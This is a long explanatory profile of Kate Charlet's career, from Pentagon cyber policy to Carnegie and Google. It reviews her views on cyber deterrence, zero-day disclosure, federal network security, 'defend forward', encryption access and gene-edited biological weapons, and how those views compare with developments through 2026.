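# Kate Charlet: her career and public views from Pentagon cyber policy to Carnegie and Google

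## Who is Kate Charlet, and what did she do in government?

Kate (Katherine) Charlet is an American technology-policy official who works on cybersecurity, privacy and the security effects of new technologies. She spent about a decade in the US government, where her last job was acting head of the Pentagon office that writes military cyber policy. In July 2017 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, named her the first director of its Technology and International Affairs Program. She later joined Google, where she leads a team of experts on privacy, safety and security policy.

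### Education and early posts

Charlet holds a bachelor's degree in molecular biology from Princeton University and a master's in strategic studies from the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, according to the Carnegie Endowment's press release on her appointment, *Carnegie Names Director for New Technology and International Affairs Program* (2017). Her Carnegie profile, *Katherine Charlet*, also lists research on questions involving both science and security at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, but gives no dates or publications for that work.

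Her government career began around 2007, if Carnegie meant "the past decade" literally in July 2017. None of her biographies explains how she entered government or gives dates for her posts, but Carnegie's profile shows that her Afghanistan and White House work came before her cyber policy work.

At the Department of Defense, she led teams working on Afghanistan strategy and policy. The IAPP's *Kate Charlet*, a later biography from a professional association for privacy specialists, gives her title as country director for Afghanistan. A country director in the Pentagon's policy organisation handles defence policy towards a single country, and the United States was then at war in Afghanistan. Neither biography connects her with a particular decision about the war.

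She also served as director for strategic planning at the National Security Council, the White House body that presidents use to coordinate foreign and defence policy. Carnegie divides her decade in government between the Pentagon and the White House, while The Cipher Brief, a security news site, places all of it at the Pentagon. Both could be right if the Pentagon lent her to the White House, a common arrangement, but neither account mentions a loan.

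Charlet then moved to cyber policy, where she was principal director and acting deputy assistant secretary. The principal director is normally second in command in such an office and often fills the top post when it is vacant. A Pentagon advisory study that finished gathering information in December 2016 lists her among its staff, so she was working on cyber matters by the end of that year.

Carnegie and The Cipher Brief say she received the Secretary of Defense Meritorious Civilian Service Award, a Pentagon honour for civilian employees. The only sources for this are her biographies, which don't give the year or the reason for the award.

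### The cyber policy office

The office Charlet headed writes policy. It does not run military networks or carry out operations in cyberspace; the second of those jobs belongs to US Cyber Command, a military command. The office's own web page, the Department of Defense's *Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Cyber Policy*, gives it responsibility for the Pentagon's cyber policy and strategy, and for bringing national policy into both. It also sets policy on:

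- cyber forces and systems, and how the military uses them;
- the place of cyber capabilities in operations and contingency plans;
- international agreements, including arms control;
- cooperation on cyber operations with other US agencies and with foreign governments.

If a war plan includes a cyber attack, the office's staff write the policy on using the capability and the guidance on fitting it into the plan. They also represent the Secretary of Defense's office in discussions with other departments. In addition, they review cyber programmes and take part in budgeting.

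According to her Carnegie biography, Charlet managed the development of the department's cyber policy and strategy, the development of cyber capabilities, and the expansion of cyber relationships with other countries. The Cipher Brief's biography is similar but describes her work on capabilities more narrowly, as guidance on their development. That fits the office better, since it provides guidance and oversight while others build the tools. Neither biography names a strategy document that she wrote or led. The Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy came out after she had left, and she commented on it while at Carnegie.

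A deputy assistant secretary is three levels below the Secretary of Defense, reporting to an assistant secretary, who reports to the under secretary for policy, who reports to the Secretary. In Charlet's time, cyber policy had no assistant secretary of its own. The cyber office came under the assistant secretary for homeland defense and global security, who was also responsible for several other subjects.

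"Acting" means she carried out the duties of the post while it had no permanent holder. Lawfare's *Kate Charlet*, a contributor's note on a national security law site, includes the word in her title, as do the Carnegie and IAPP biographies. The Cipher Brief includes it only in the text, not in the heading. By October 2018 the post had a permanent holder, Ed Wilson, who had retired from the Air Force that year. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) listed Wilson as a speaker and Charlet as moderator at an event that month.

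Congress later required a higher-ranking official for cyber policy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023. The Department of Defense (2024) created the post, assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, on 20 March 2024. The assistant secretary supervises all Pentagon policy on cyber operations, answers to the under secretary for policy, and is also the principal cyber advisor, who counsels the Secretary of Defense on military cyber forces. The deputy assistant secretary, Charlet's old post, now reports through the assistant secretary. Ashley Manning, a career official, performed the duties until Michael Sulmeyer became the first assistant secretary on 6 August, as the Department of Defense (2024) announced later that month.

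The names have since changed again. The renamed Department of War's staff list, *Meet the Team*, gives Katherine Sutton as assistant secretary for cyber policy and Meredith Wallace as deputy assistant secretary for cyber operations policy. The deputy's mission has hardly changed, and *Deputy Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Operations Policy*, the department's page on the post, matches the older version almost word for word apart from the new names. The main change since 2017 is that the holder of Charlet's former post now has a superior who works on cyber policy full time and advises the Secretary directly.

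### The Defense Science Board task forces

Carnegie also says Charlet held "senior advisory roles" on three bodies that studied cybersecurity for the government. Two were task forces of the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. The board's reports do not necessarily represent Pentagon policy. Readers can use the membership lists in those reports to check what she did.

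The first of these reports, the Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence*, came out in February 2017 after a two-year study. James N. Miller, a former under secretary of defense for policy, led the group with James Gosler of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The report lists Charlet and Jonathan Reiber, both from the office of the under secretary for policy, as executive secretaries rather than members. Executive secretaries on such studies are serving officials who support the members and connect them to the department. Charlet was therefore close to the work, but the conclusions belong to the members and are not evidence of her own opinions.

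The task force had to work out what the United States would need to deter cyber attacks on itself and its allies. It defined deterrence as convincing an adversary that an attack would bring it more harm than gain. There are two ways to do this. Deterrence by denial lowers the expected gain through better defences and systems that keep working under attack. It works against many adversaries at once and doesn't depend on knowing who attacked. Deterrence by cost imposition raises the expected harm by threatening retaliation, so the defender must be able to identify the attacker with high confidence.

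The members also distinguished cyber attacks, which they defined as interfering with the availability or integrity of data or systems, from what they called costly cyber intrusions. China's theft of American companies' intellectual property and Russia's 2016 hack of US political parties were intrusions under this definition. Both did harm, and the task force wanted to deter such intrusions as well. In *Cyber Deterrence*, their joint statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 2 March, Fields and Miller (2017) emphasized major attacks, largely by foreign states. Craig Fields chaired the board.

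The task force based much of its argument on the expectation that the most capable adversaries would stay well ahead of American efforts to defend critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, for at least another decade. Denial alone could not deter Russia or China in that period, so deterrence had to rely more on the threat of retaliation. For Iran and North Korea, the task force recommended relying mainly on denial, with retaliation in support, because it thought it unacceptable for smaller powers to hold American infrastructure at risk. It also worried about a steady run of smaller attacks and intrusions that might each be minor but would do serious damage together.

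Three main recommendations followed:

1. **Plan a separate deterrence campaign for each adversary.** The plans should run from peacetime through crisis to war, and should give leaders more possible responses, some of them outside cyberspace.
2. **Protect a "thin line" of strike forces against cyber attack.** A selected set of cyber, nuclear and conventional long-range weapons, with the systems that support them, should be able to survive even an all-out attack and strike back.
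3. **Improve the capabilities underneath deterrence.** These include identifying attackers, making the rest of the armed forces more resilient, protecting vital infrastructure, and recruiting and keeping skilled staff.

The second and most distinctive recommendation was to work urgently on protecting the forces needed for a credible threat of retaliation, rather than protect everything to the same standard. Such a threat carries little weight if the attacker can disable the weapons first, and the task force judged that the military's heavy dependence on information technology made this a real danger. For nuclear weapons, it wanted the head of US Strategic Command to assess every year how well they would withstand a first-rate cyber attack, with a stated degree of confidence.

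Some of the work would have fallen to Charlet's part of the Pentagon. The task force asked the under secretary for policy to draft guidance on what cyber commitments the United States should make to its allies, and on how to respond to their requests for offensive cyber capabilities. Most of the other proposals also concerned the military, as C4ISRNET's *DoD scientists* (2017), a trade-press account, noted, though a few involved civilian agencies. The task force's members accepted that deterrence has limits. Terrorists might attack even if punishment were certain, and an enemy already fighting a major war with the United States would have little reason to spare U.S. military networks.

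The second task force asked how the United States could use cyber capabilities to pursue its own strategic aims. It met monthly from October 2016 to September 2017. Its full report is classified, but the Defense Science Board released an executive summary, *Task Force on Cyber as a Strategic Capability* (2018). It lists Charlet as one of five government advisors, again from the under secretary for policy's office. The others came from the Pentagon's intelligence office, Cyber Command and the National Security Council. Carnegie announced her appointment in July 2017, so she had probably left the Pentagon before the meetings ended.

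This task force found existing American cyber strategy "stalled, self-limiting, and focused on tactical outcomes". It said that the rules often got in the way of using cyber capabilities at all, and that approval took too long. It also argued that cyber forces needed regular experience of real operations because training was no substitute. The task force wanted the under secretary for policy to lead work on a new presidential directive, which would start from the premise that some level of conflict in cyberspace is always under way and would leave more decisions to the head of Cyber Command. It called defence a necessary foundation for offence and did not treat offence as a replacement for security.

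These criticisms concerned policy in the field where Charlet's office worked. The summary does not include any of the government advisors' opinions of them, so her name on the list does not show that she agreed.

### The Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity

The third body, the Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity, had a wider, mostly civilian subject. President Barack Obama set it up by executive order and asked it how to make the digital economy more secure. Congressional leaders of both parties recommended four of its 12 members and the president selected the rest, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which provided the Commission's secretariat. Thomas Donilon, a former national security advisor, was chair, and Samuel Palmisano, a former head of IBM, was vice chair.

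The Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity delivered its *Report on Securing and Growing the Digital Economy* to Obama on 1 December 2016, a few weeks before Donald Trump took office. The report contains 16 recommendations and 53 more specific actions, many of them for the incoming administration. The commission proposed moving all civilian agencies onto a single network and appointing an ambassador for cybersecurity. It also wanted the government to train 100,000 new cybersecurity practitioners by 2020, and an independent organisation to design a security label for technology products, similar to the nutritional label on food.

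Charlet was not one of the 12 commissioners. The Defense Department and several other agencies lent the Commission subject experts and staff, who worked at its direction and did not represent their agencies. Such a loan would explain the advisory role in her biographies, which are the only evidence for that role. Her name is not on the long list of attendees in the minutes of the public meeting on 19 September 2016 (Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity, 2016), but this is weak evidence either way, since an adviser did not need to attend every public session.

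## What did she argue about cyber operations and network security?

### The move to Carnegie

In July 2017, Charlet took over the Carnegie Endowment's new Technology and International Affairs Program, which she was to lead with George Perkovich, Carnegie's vice president for studies. The programme included Carnegie's existing Cyber Policy Initiative, co-directed by Ariel Levite and Tim Maurer, and Carnegie planned to add initiatives on artificial intelligence and biotechnology. Charlet said the programme aimed to capture the promise of new technologies while reducing their risks.

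Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy, so the pieces she signed there represent her own views, or hers and her co-authors'. She published at least three on cyber policy in her first 15 months and signed another in 2019 as a member of a working group.

### Software flaws that governments keep secret

The earliest of these pieces concerned "zero-days", software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about. A government that finds one can tell the vendor, who can then issue a fix, but the government loses a way into its adversaries' computers. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it, which leaves everyone who runs the software exposed to anyone else who finds it. In the United States, officials from several agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

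The US government published the charter of that process, which lists the agencies that take part and the criteria they use, on 15 November 2017. Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson (2017) welcomed the decision the same day in *It’s Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities*, and saw no further reason to keep such a policy secret. Sasha Romanosky was a RAND Corporation researcher who had also advised the Pentagon on cyber policy, and Bert Thompson was a former junior fellow at Carnegie.

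Their main concern was how governments outside the United States handled zero-days. US intelligence officials had told Congress that more than 30 countries were acquiring offensive cyber capabilities, but few governments had explained their approach to these flaws. Britain's signals intelligence agency reportedly disclosed more than 20 flaws to vendors in 2016, but said little about how it decided which to disclose or whether it kept others. Canada's equivalent confirmed that a panel of its own experts reviewed flaws, but gave few details.

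The authors asked every government that uses zero-days to take three steps:

1. Acknowledge openly that it weighs the national security gain from keeping a flaw against the benefit of disclosing it.
2. Build a process that covers all zero-days and includes officials who speak for commerce, critical infrastructure and the public's security.
3. Discuss its principles and procedures with outside academics, policy advocates and security professionals.

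They did not ask other countries to copy the American model, and they accepted that full transparency was unrealistic. They expected setting up a process to be useful in itself, because officials would have to decide what they valued and get better at fixing flaws in their own networks. Countries with a process could also share information about flaws with their allies. The authors thought Russia and North Korea might not be interested.

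These requests are modest, since a country could take all three steps without disclosing any flaw it finds. The authors also recognized that equities processes deal only with the flaw itself. Many security professionals also want to know how governments obtain flaws, how long they use them, and how they stop others from stealing the hacking tools built on them. Most of that is classified, and the authors proposed only that both sides discuss it in good faith.

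### Federal networks

In April 2018 Charlet turned to the US government's own computers. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published her report for its Cyber Security Project. The project's director was Michael Sulmeyer, the future assistant secretary, who had worked with her at the Pentagon. Charlet, in *Understanding Federal Cybersecurity*, described networks that serve more than 100 agencies and millions of employees, and argued that the agencies had failed to keep up with the threat. She gave five underlying problems:

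- Each agency manages its own risk and chooses its own security measures, but full centralisation would make it harder to adapt those measures to an agency's needs.
- Some agency heads manage cyber risk actively and others do not, and the powers of chief information officers vary widely.
- The Department of Homeland Security and the White House budget office have only some means of making a poorly performing agency act.
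- Security is expensive, and the government's budget cycle is rigid.
- No single body in Congress has the full picture, and legal requirements are scattered across many bills.

She was more cautious on the first problem than the Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity, which had proposed a single network for all civilian agencies. She saw drawbacks in both arrangements and did not choose between them.

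Charlet (2018) set out her recommendations separately on Carnegie's website, in *Government in the Crosshairs*, beginning with funding. Congress had appropriated $100 million for fiscal year 2018 to replace outdated government technology, about 3 per cent of the $3.1 billion that the Obama administration had roughly calculated was needed. She called the appropriation "a drop in the bucket". She wanted a much larger initial investment, with the savings from newer systems funding further modernisation. In an interview with MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, she was more sympathetic to Congress and said that even $100 million had probably been difficult to get.

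Her most substantial proposal was to change what agencies try to protect. Since 2015 the White House had told them to list their "high value assets". The Office of Management and Budget's *Cybersecurity Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2015) defined these as systems, facilities and data of particular interest to potential adversaries. Charlet thought the lists useful but incomplete, because an attacker could stop an agency's work by disabling a system it had not thought important enough to list. She wanted each agency to identify first its core functions, then the network infrastructure behind each one, and finally ways to keep the function going if an attack disabled that infrastructure.

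Suppose an immigration agency did this. One of its core functions is deciding applications, which requires a case database, a staff login service, an interview calendar and links between local offices. The database would already be on the list of high value assets because it holds personal information on millions of people. The calendar probably would not be, since it is of little use to a foreign spy, but losing it would halt interviews across the country. In the third step, the agency might decide to keep a daily offline copy of the calendar so that interviews could continue while technicians restored the system.

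The 2015 plan had already directed agencies to identify the assets behind their essential functions, but Charlet wanted them to start with the function and work back to the equipment.

She also asked the National Security Council to lead work on benchmarks for how strong an attack each function should withstand. Some functions might be so important that even the most sophisticated adversary should not be able to disrupt them. Where the government could not protect a function that well against Russia or China, it would need to deter them instead. She cited the Defense Science Board's deterrence task force for a similar approach.

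Charlet also recommended a plan for when and why the Department of Homeland Security should use its power, dating from 2014, to order other agencies to take specific security measures. The department had used the power only six times. She saw some value in this restraint, because it gave each order more weight.

She cited the federal "Cyber Sprint", a 30-day drive to fix basic weaknesses, as evidence that steady, modest progress works. Her report mistakenly dates it to 2016. The Office of Management and Budget says it began on 12 June 2015, soon after data breaches at the government's personnel office, and MeriTalk's article on her recommendations also gives 2015.

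The results still fit her argument that there were limited means of making agencies act. During the Sprint, civilian agencies raised their use of strong authentication, such as identity cards that staff need to log in, from 42 to 72 per cent, and from 33 to nearly 75 per cent for users with special access rights. But only 14 of 24 agencies met the authentication goals, according to Defense Daily's *OMB Releases Cyber Sprint Results*. The other ten fell short despite direct pressure from the White House.

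### "Defend forward" and the 2018 Pentagon strategy

In September 2018 the Pentagon released a summary of its new cyber strategy, and Charlet responded with ten points in *The Pentagon's Cyber Strategy*, published by The Cipher Brief. The phrase that attracted most attention, "defend forward", meant that military cyber operators would work outside US borders to disrupt hostile activity close to its source, for example by disabling a server that hackers were about to use against an American network.

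Charlet considered this an evolution of the 2015 strategy, under which the Pentagon was already responsible for defending the nation in cyberspace. She argued that the armed forces had always operated abroad in every other domain, while the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI had the main responsibility at home.

She found it "far more notable" that these operations would take place daily. Pentagon officials had long debated whether to prepare cyber operations only for crises and wars or to do more in the grey area between peace and armed conflict. The new strategy favoured doing more. Charlet agreed, because many small hostile campaigns can add up to a serious danger. But she warned that more frequent operations meant more chances for mistakes, could make cyberspace less stable over time, and might distract the Pentagon from preparing for a major conflict.

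Her time in government left her sympathetic to both sides. As acting head of cyber policy, she had "felt keenly" the Pentagon's frustration at how hard it was to take even reasonable action. Since then, she had worried that the correction would go too far and lead to "ill-considered operations" driven more by frustration than good sense. When approvals were reported to be getting faster, as the second Defense Science Board task force had wanted, Charlet saw the reports as a reason for the Pentagon to develop a stronger habit of using its cyber power responsibly.

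She also criticised parts of the cyber strategy. She doubted that "lethality", a theme of the wider defence strategy, was central to cyberspace, because armed forces use networks so much for defence and supply. She called the cyber strategy's treatment of allies "uninspired" and wanted bolder work on resilience, again citing the Defense Science Board. But she forgave its "occasional chest-thumping" because she agreed that the US position in cyberspace was unacceptable.

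Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University scholar, also thought the concept of "defending forward" was older than the phrase. In *The Implications of Defending Forward in the New Pentagon Cyber Strategy*, he described how the National Security Agency had once broken into infrastructure used by Chinese military hackers, traced it back to the hackers' own computers, and used what it learned to block their intrusions. He worried that a country that finds intruders in an important network cannot easily tell whether they are spying or preparing an attack, and he expected "defending forward" to be even harder to distinguish from attacking. He also noticed that controlling escalation, an explicit goal in 2015, had largely disappeared.

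Lyu Jinghua, a visiting scholar in Charlet's own programme, viewed the Pentagon's cyber strategy less favourably. In *A Chinese Perspective on the Pentagon's Cyber Strategy*, Lyu (2018) saw a real change towards a more proactive and potentially escalatory approach. Lyu feared a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself lead others to respond in kind until all are less secure, and recommended self-restraint.

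Charlet and Lyu differed partly because they started from different documents. Charlet compared "defend forward" with the 2015 mission of defending the nation, while Lyu compared it with "active cyber defense", a 2011 concept that covered only the Pentagon's own networks. Charlet, Buchanan and Lyu all saw a risk of instability. Charlet accepted the risk with conditions, Buchanan thought taking it might prove wise, and Lyu thought restraint was safer.

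### What became of the concept

"Defend forward" outlasted the administration that introduced it. In *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* (2026), a collection of comments from the British defence think tank RUSI, the scholar Erica Lonergan traced it from 2018 through the Biden administration's defence cyber strategy to the national cyber strategy of March 2026. She saw a growing consensus that the United States should worry less about escalation. The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* (2026) also describes the latest strategy as an evolution, even though it makes offensive operations a routine policy tool.

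Charlet was right to expect more frequent operations. Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, 25 per cent more than in 2024, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). The director gave Congress these figures without elaborating, so they don't show whether any of the missions were ill-considered. Frequent operations, which Charlet had singled out in 2018 as the notable change, were by then the official position. Sutton (2026), the assistant secretary for cyber policy, testified in the same month as the director that the United States must "operate every day" in cyberspace.

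Two of her complaints also apply to the 2026 national strategy. It has no framework for working with allies on offensive operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats*. It also contains open boasts about operations in Iran and Venezuela, which CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* contrasts with the near silence of earlier administrations.

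The largest departure from 2018 is the role of private companies. The national strategy promised them incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks, and Tucker (2026) reported in *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns* that the White House authorised cyber firms to strike foreign targets in August. Under the concept Charlet defended, the Pentagon's own operators did this work. Her worry about poor judgement seems to apply more strongly when companies carry out the operations. The Pentagon was also preparing its own new cyber strategy. In early September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that officials had previewed an emphasis on offence, AI and closer ties with industry.

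### Small attackers with AI tools

Charlet's last point in 2018 was that the published summary had left some questions open. One was how the Pentagon would deal with small but increasingly capable attackers who are harder to deter and have AI-driven hacking tools.

Such tools are now widely used. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explained that the attackers use cheap AI models and software originally designed to test an organisation's defences. The software searches a network exhaustively, learns immediately from failed attempts and costs little to run.

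The rise supports much of Charlet's concern, with two differences. First, states use the tools too. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent one. Second, the attackers have not gained new methods. The NCSC found that they were exploiting familiar weaknesses, that the tools were easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

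This suggests at least a partial answer to her question. Better basic defences work against an attacker whom nobody can identify or deter, and she had recommended them for federal agencies five months before she asked it. The answer may not last, since the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects that future tools could be stealthier. In December the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the most advanced models had changed the risk for all organisations.

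### The Encryption Working Group

Charlet did the rest of her security work at Carnegie jointly with others. In 2018 Carnegie and Princeton University convened a group to discuss whether the police should have a way into encrypted data. Two years earlier the FBI had gone to court to make Apple help it open an iPhone in a terrorism case. Apple objected that this would endanger its other customers. The FBI then opened the phone without Apple's help, so the courts never decided the question.

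The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019) lists Charlet as one of 21 members of the group that wrote it. The others included former senior officials of the FBI, CIA and National Security Agency, privacy and civil rights advocates, and computer scientists. More people took part anonymously, according to the project's web page, Carnegie's *Encryption Working Group*. The paper does not identify Charlet's own opinions.

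The group mainly argued that people should stop debating encryption as a single subject. They separated data at rest, such as photographs and notes stored on a phone, from data in motion, such as a message travelling between two phones. Modern messaging systems protect each message with its own temporary key. To give the police access, a company would have to record or store those keys, which would weaken everyone's protection and create a huge target for criminals and foreign spies. The group found no promising way to avoid this and advised against policy changes on data in motion for now.

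Phones seemed a better subject for discussion, partly because they are the devices the police most often ask about. The members then narrowed the subject further:

- They concentrated on key escrow, in which a copy of the decryption key exists for authorised use. The main alternative was to send a suspect's phone a special software update, but people who feared such updates might also refuse the ones that fix security flaws.
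- They preferred to keep the key on the phone itself, because a break-in at a central store could expose a great many users at once.
- They wanted the police to need the phone in their hands to recover the key, which would rule out remote attacks on many phones.

In the paper's example, the FBI arrests a suspected money launderer who refuses to give her password. Agents get a warrant, extract a key that works only on her phone, and read the files.

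The members agreed on eight principles and nine test cases for judging proposals, but they did not endorse this design or conclude that any existing proposal would work. They disagreed significantly over whether companies should have to build in access at all. Under the principles, a proposal should, for instance, require legal authorisation, be impractical to turn into mass surveillance, and not worsen existing inequalities in policing. The test cases include a foreign border officer who seizes a traveller's phone and a dishonest employee at the manufacturer.

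Techdirt, a technology blog that supports strong encryption, called this the correct framework in *Encryption Working Group Releases Paper To 'Move The Conversation Forward'*. Its writer was extremely sceptical that any proposal could pass the tests, and doubted that the paper would change the debate, because officials who demanded access had shown little interest in discussing the drawbacks. There was scepticism inside the group too. Two members, Susan Landau and Ronald Rivest, had helped write a technical analysis of a leading design for phone access, and the paper cites that analysis among the sceptical responses. The police also had reason to be disappointed, because encrypted messaging was one of their main complaints and the group had advised leaving it alone.

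## What did she argue about biological weapons and artificial intelligence at Carnegie?

Charlet's programme at Carnegie also covered biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). In 2018 she wrote an essay on biological weapons. The following year she and five others wrote an article on which countries stood to gain from AI. She also drew up a plan that year with the law professor Danielle Citron for election campaigns facing faked videos.

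### Why states gave up biological weapons

Gene editing lets scientists change an organism's DNA directly, and by 2018 a tool called CRISPR had made this much quicker and more accurate. In *The New Killer Pathogens*, an essay in the international relations magazine *Foreign Affairs*, Charlet (2018) asked whether the technology could tempt governments to revive old biological weapons programmes or start new ones. The subject combined her two fields, since she had studied molecular biology before working in defence.

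Biological weapons have some obvious attractions for a government. They are fairly cheap, the equipment is the same as for medical research, and an attack can look like a natural outbreak. Even so, most countries that developed them later stopped. Charlet explained this mainly by their practical drawbacks:

- Symptoms take time to appear, which limits the weapons' use on a battlefield.
- The target population can protect itself with vaccines and other measures.
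- Large attacks are hard to carry out reliably. Charlet cited the biological warfare expert W. Seth Carus, who believed that only the United States and the Soviet Union had overcome this.
- The disease can spread back to the attacker. Japan's attacks on China in the 1930s and 1940s killed at least tens of thousands of Chinese people by most estimates, but probably also well over a thousand Japanese.

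Britain stopped developing offensive biological weapons in the late 1950s, after disappointing tests. President Richard Nixon ended the more advanced American programme in 1969, partly because he was unsure that it helped national security.

A state that reconsidered would also have to break the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons and had 180 parties when Charlet wrote. Charlet thought the convention mattered, though critics often complain that it has no real means of enforcement, because it had helped to make the use of such weapons unacceptable and gave other countries a reason to punish any state that used them.

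### What gene editing changes

Charlet considered how far the new techniques might loosen each constraint. She expected the largest change in how well the weapons work.

| Constraint | Effect of gene editing, according to Charlet |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Could make pathogens deadlier or harder to treat, and large attacks easier |
| Cost | Makes the editing cheaper, but hardly affects the cost of manufacturing and delivering a weapon |
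| Secrecy | Little change, because states could already hide a programme behind legitimate research |
| Punishment by other states | Still a strong deterrent, if investigators can identify the attacker |

She did not revisit the danger that a biological weapon poses to the attacker's own people. A disease engineered to spread faster would seem to increase that danger, which supports her view that gene editing need not change the basic calculation as much as some feared.

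In *The new bio-weapon risks*, a summary of the essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Eaves (2018) also pointed out that the US military itself funds biotechnology. The military calls this work defensive, but defensive and offensive research can look quite similar.

Charlet was sceptical about biological weapons aimed at one person or one ethnic group, because they would be hard to design and test, and governments have much easier ways to assassinate people. She still wanted governments to watch for them, because apartheid South Africa was believed to have explored similar aims.

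Charlet worried most that lower cost, easier access and greater effectiveness might together persuade small and "rogue" states that biological weapons were worth having, even if major powers were not persuaded. This is plausible, but the deterrents she relied on are weakest against those same states. North Korea and Syria, her examples, already faced sanctions and military containment, so they had less to lose by becoming outcasts. She answered that the United States and its allies would almost certainly respond to an attack with force.

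She also thought that a country caught misusing gene editing could lose access to the technology's benefits in medicine and farming. That threat means little to a country that gets few of those benefits, which was one reason she wanted the new technologies to be affordable and widely available.

### Her remedies and the treaty talks

Charlet recommended strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. As a first step, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would publicly commit to using gene editing only for peaceful purposes and invite other states to join them.

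Above all, she wanted countries to get better at detecting outbreaks, producing vaccines and treatments quickly, and tracing pathogens to their source. An attacker has less to gain if the target can contain the disease. This is deterrence by denial, which the Defense Science Board task force had applied to cyber attacks. She proposed an international strategy to coordinate the work and criticised planned cuts of $80 million to American programmes for preparedness and emerging diseases.

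She argued that these defences would save lives "even if no one ever conducted a purposeful attack". The COVID-19 pandemic, which began less than two years later, supported her case for preparing for natural outbreaks, but it did not show whether good preparation deters an attacker.

Progress on the treaty has been slow. Its members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen it, and put verification back on the agenda after a 21-year deadlock. The group's December 2025 session ended without agreement on a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). At a meeting of treaty members the following week, the United States presented a proposal on AI and verification, though CBW Events noted that many aspects were unresolved.

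By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed most of the wording but had only one five-day session left, from 7 to 11 December. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) recorded a warning from the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". One of the hardest questions is when a state may refuse to export biological materials and technology, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Some countries put access for peaceful purposes first, while others want to keep the right to block transfers that could help a weapons programme. Charlet also wanted the benefits of biotechnology to spread widely, but her essay did not discuss export restrictions.

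### State programmes since 2018

Charlet wrote that no country was "openly pursuing" biological weapons, a wording that allows for secret programmes. In its April compliance report, the US State Department (2025) assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes in violation of the treaty. It also had concerns about Iran's and China's research, but did not conclude that either country currently had an offensive programme. These are American judgements, and some of the supporting information is classified.

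The findings on Russia complicate her proposal for a joint statement, since Russia is one of the five countries she wanted to lead it. They also suggest that a major power's biological weapons programme can continue without any new incentive from gene editing. In the State Department's view, Russia absorbed the Soviet programme and never dismantled it.

North Korea is closer to the kind of state that worried Charlet, and the State Department says the country can now use CRISPR. But the department also says North Korea has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s, so gene editing cannot have been the original reason for the programme. The department's report does not show any small state starting a programme because of the new techniques.

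### Does AI change the argument?

The essay does not mention AI, which is now central to the debate. In August 2026, the journal *Science* published research in which a Stanford University team used AI to design new viruses. Scientific American reported that the viruses infect only bacteria and are more than 90 per cent similar to existing ones. The magazine called the safeguards around the work welcome but largely voluntary.

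Charlet had argued that cheaper gene editing does not reduce most of the work of making a biological weapon. That still seems at least partly true with AI. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) said that AI-enabled biology still requires a large amount of manual laboratory work, which it described as a barrier to weapons. But a former official told Axios that AI helps people with limited experience carry out experiments more successfully. Charlet's argument was about the price of the remaining steps, and AI may also reduce the skill they require.

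This matters most for terrorists and other groups outside government. Charlet accepted that gene editing increased the risk from them, but she concentrated on states because a state programme could also set off arms races and wars. Recent writers often put more emphasis on terrorists. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argues that terrorists, who managed only crude weapons of low lethality in the years after 2001, will probably be able to create pathogens with AI and synthetic biology. Nabi (2026), in *Biodefense Blind Spot*, agrees with Charlet that international norms restrain states, but argues that these norms do nothing to stop people who reject them.

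Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened and that experts still disagree about the danger. However, Kaelber (2026) reports in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the AI company Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking its Claude model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These requests show that some people are trying, but not that they could build a weapon.

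Her remedies have held up better than her emphasis on states. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, published in August 2026, also recommends detection, tracing and rapid response to make an attack less attractive. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, called for layered defences before AI-enabled weapons become more advanced.

But Charlet had stressed that her proposals needed no new regulation that would stifle American business. The Belfer Center report acknowledges that regulation has costs but recommends a good deal of it, including mandatory safety tests for advanced AI models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Research from the Carnegie Endowment in 2024 had also called for stricter DNA screening and guardrails on AI. These measures address an earlier stage than most of hers, because they aim to stop someone from making a pathogen.

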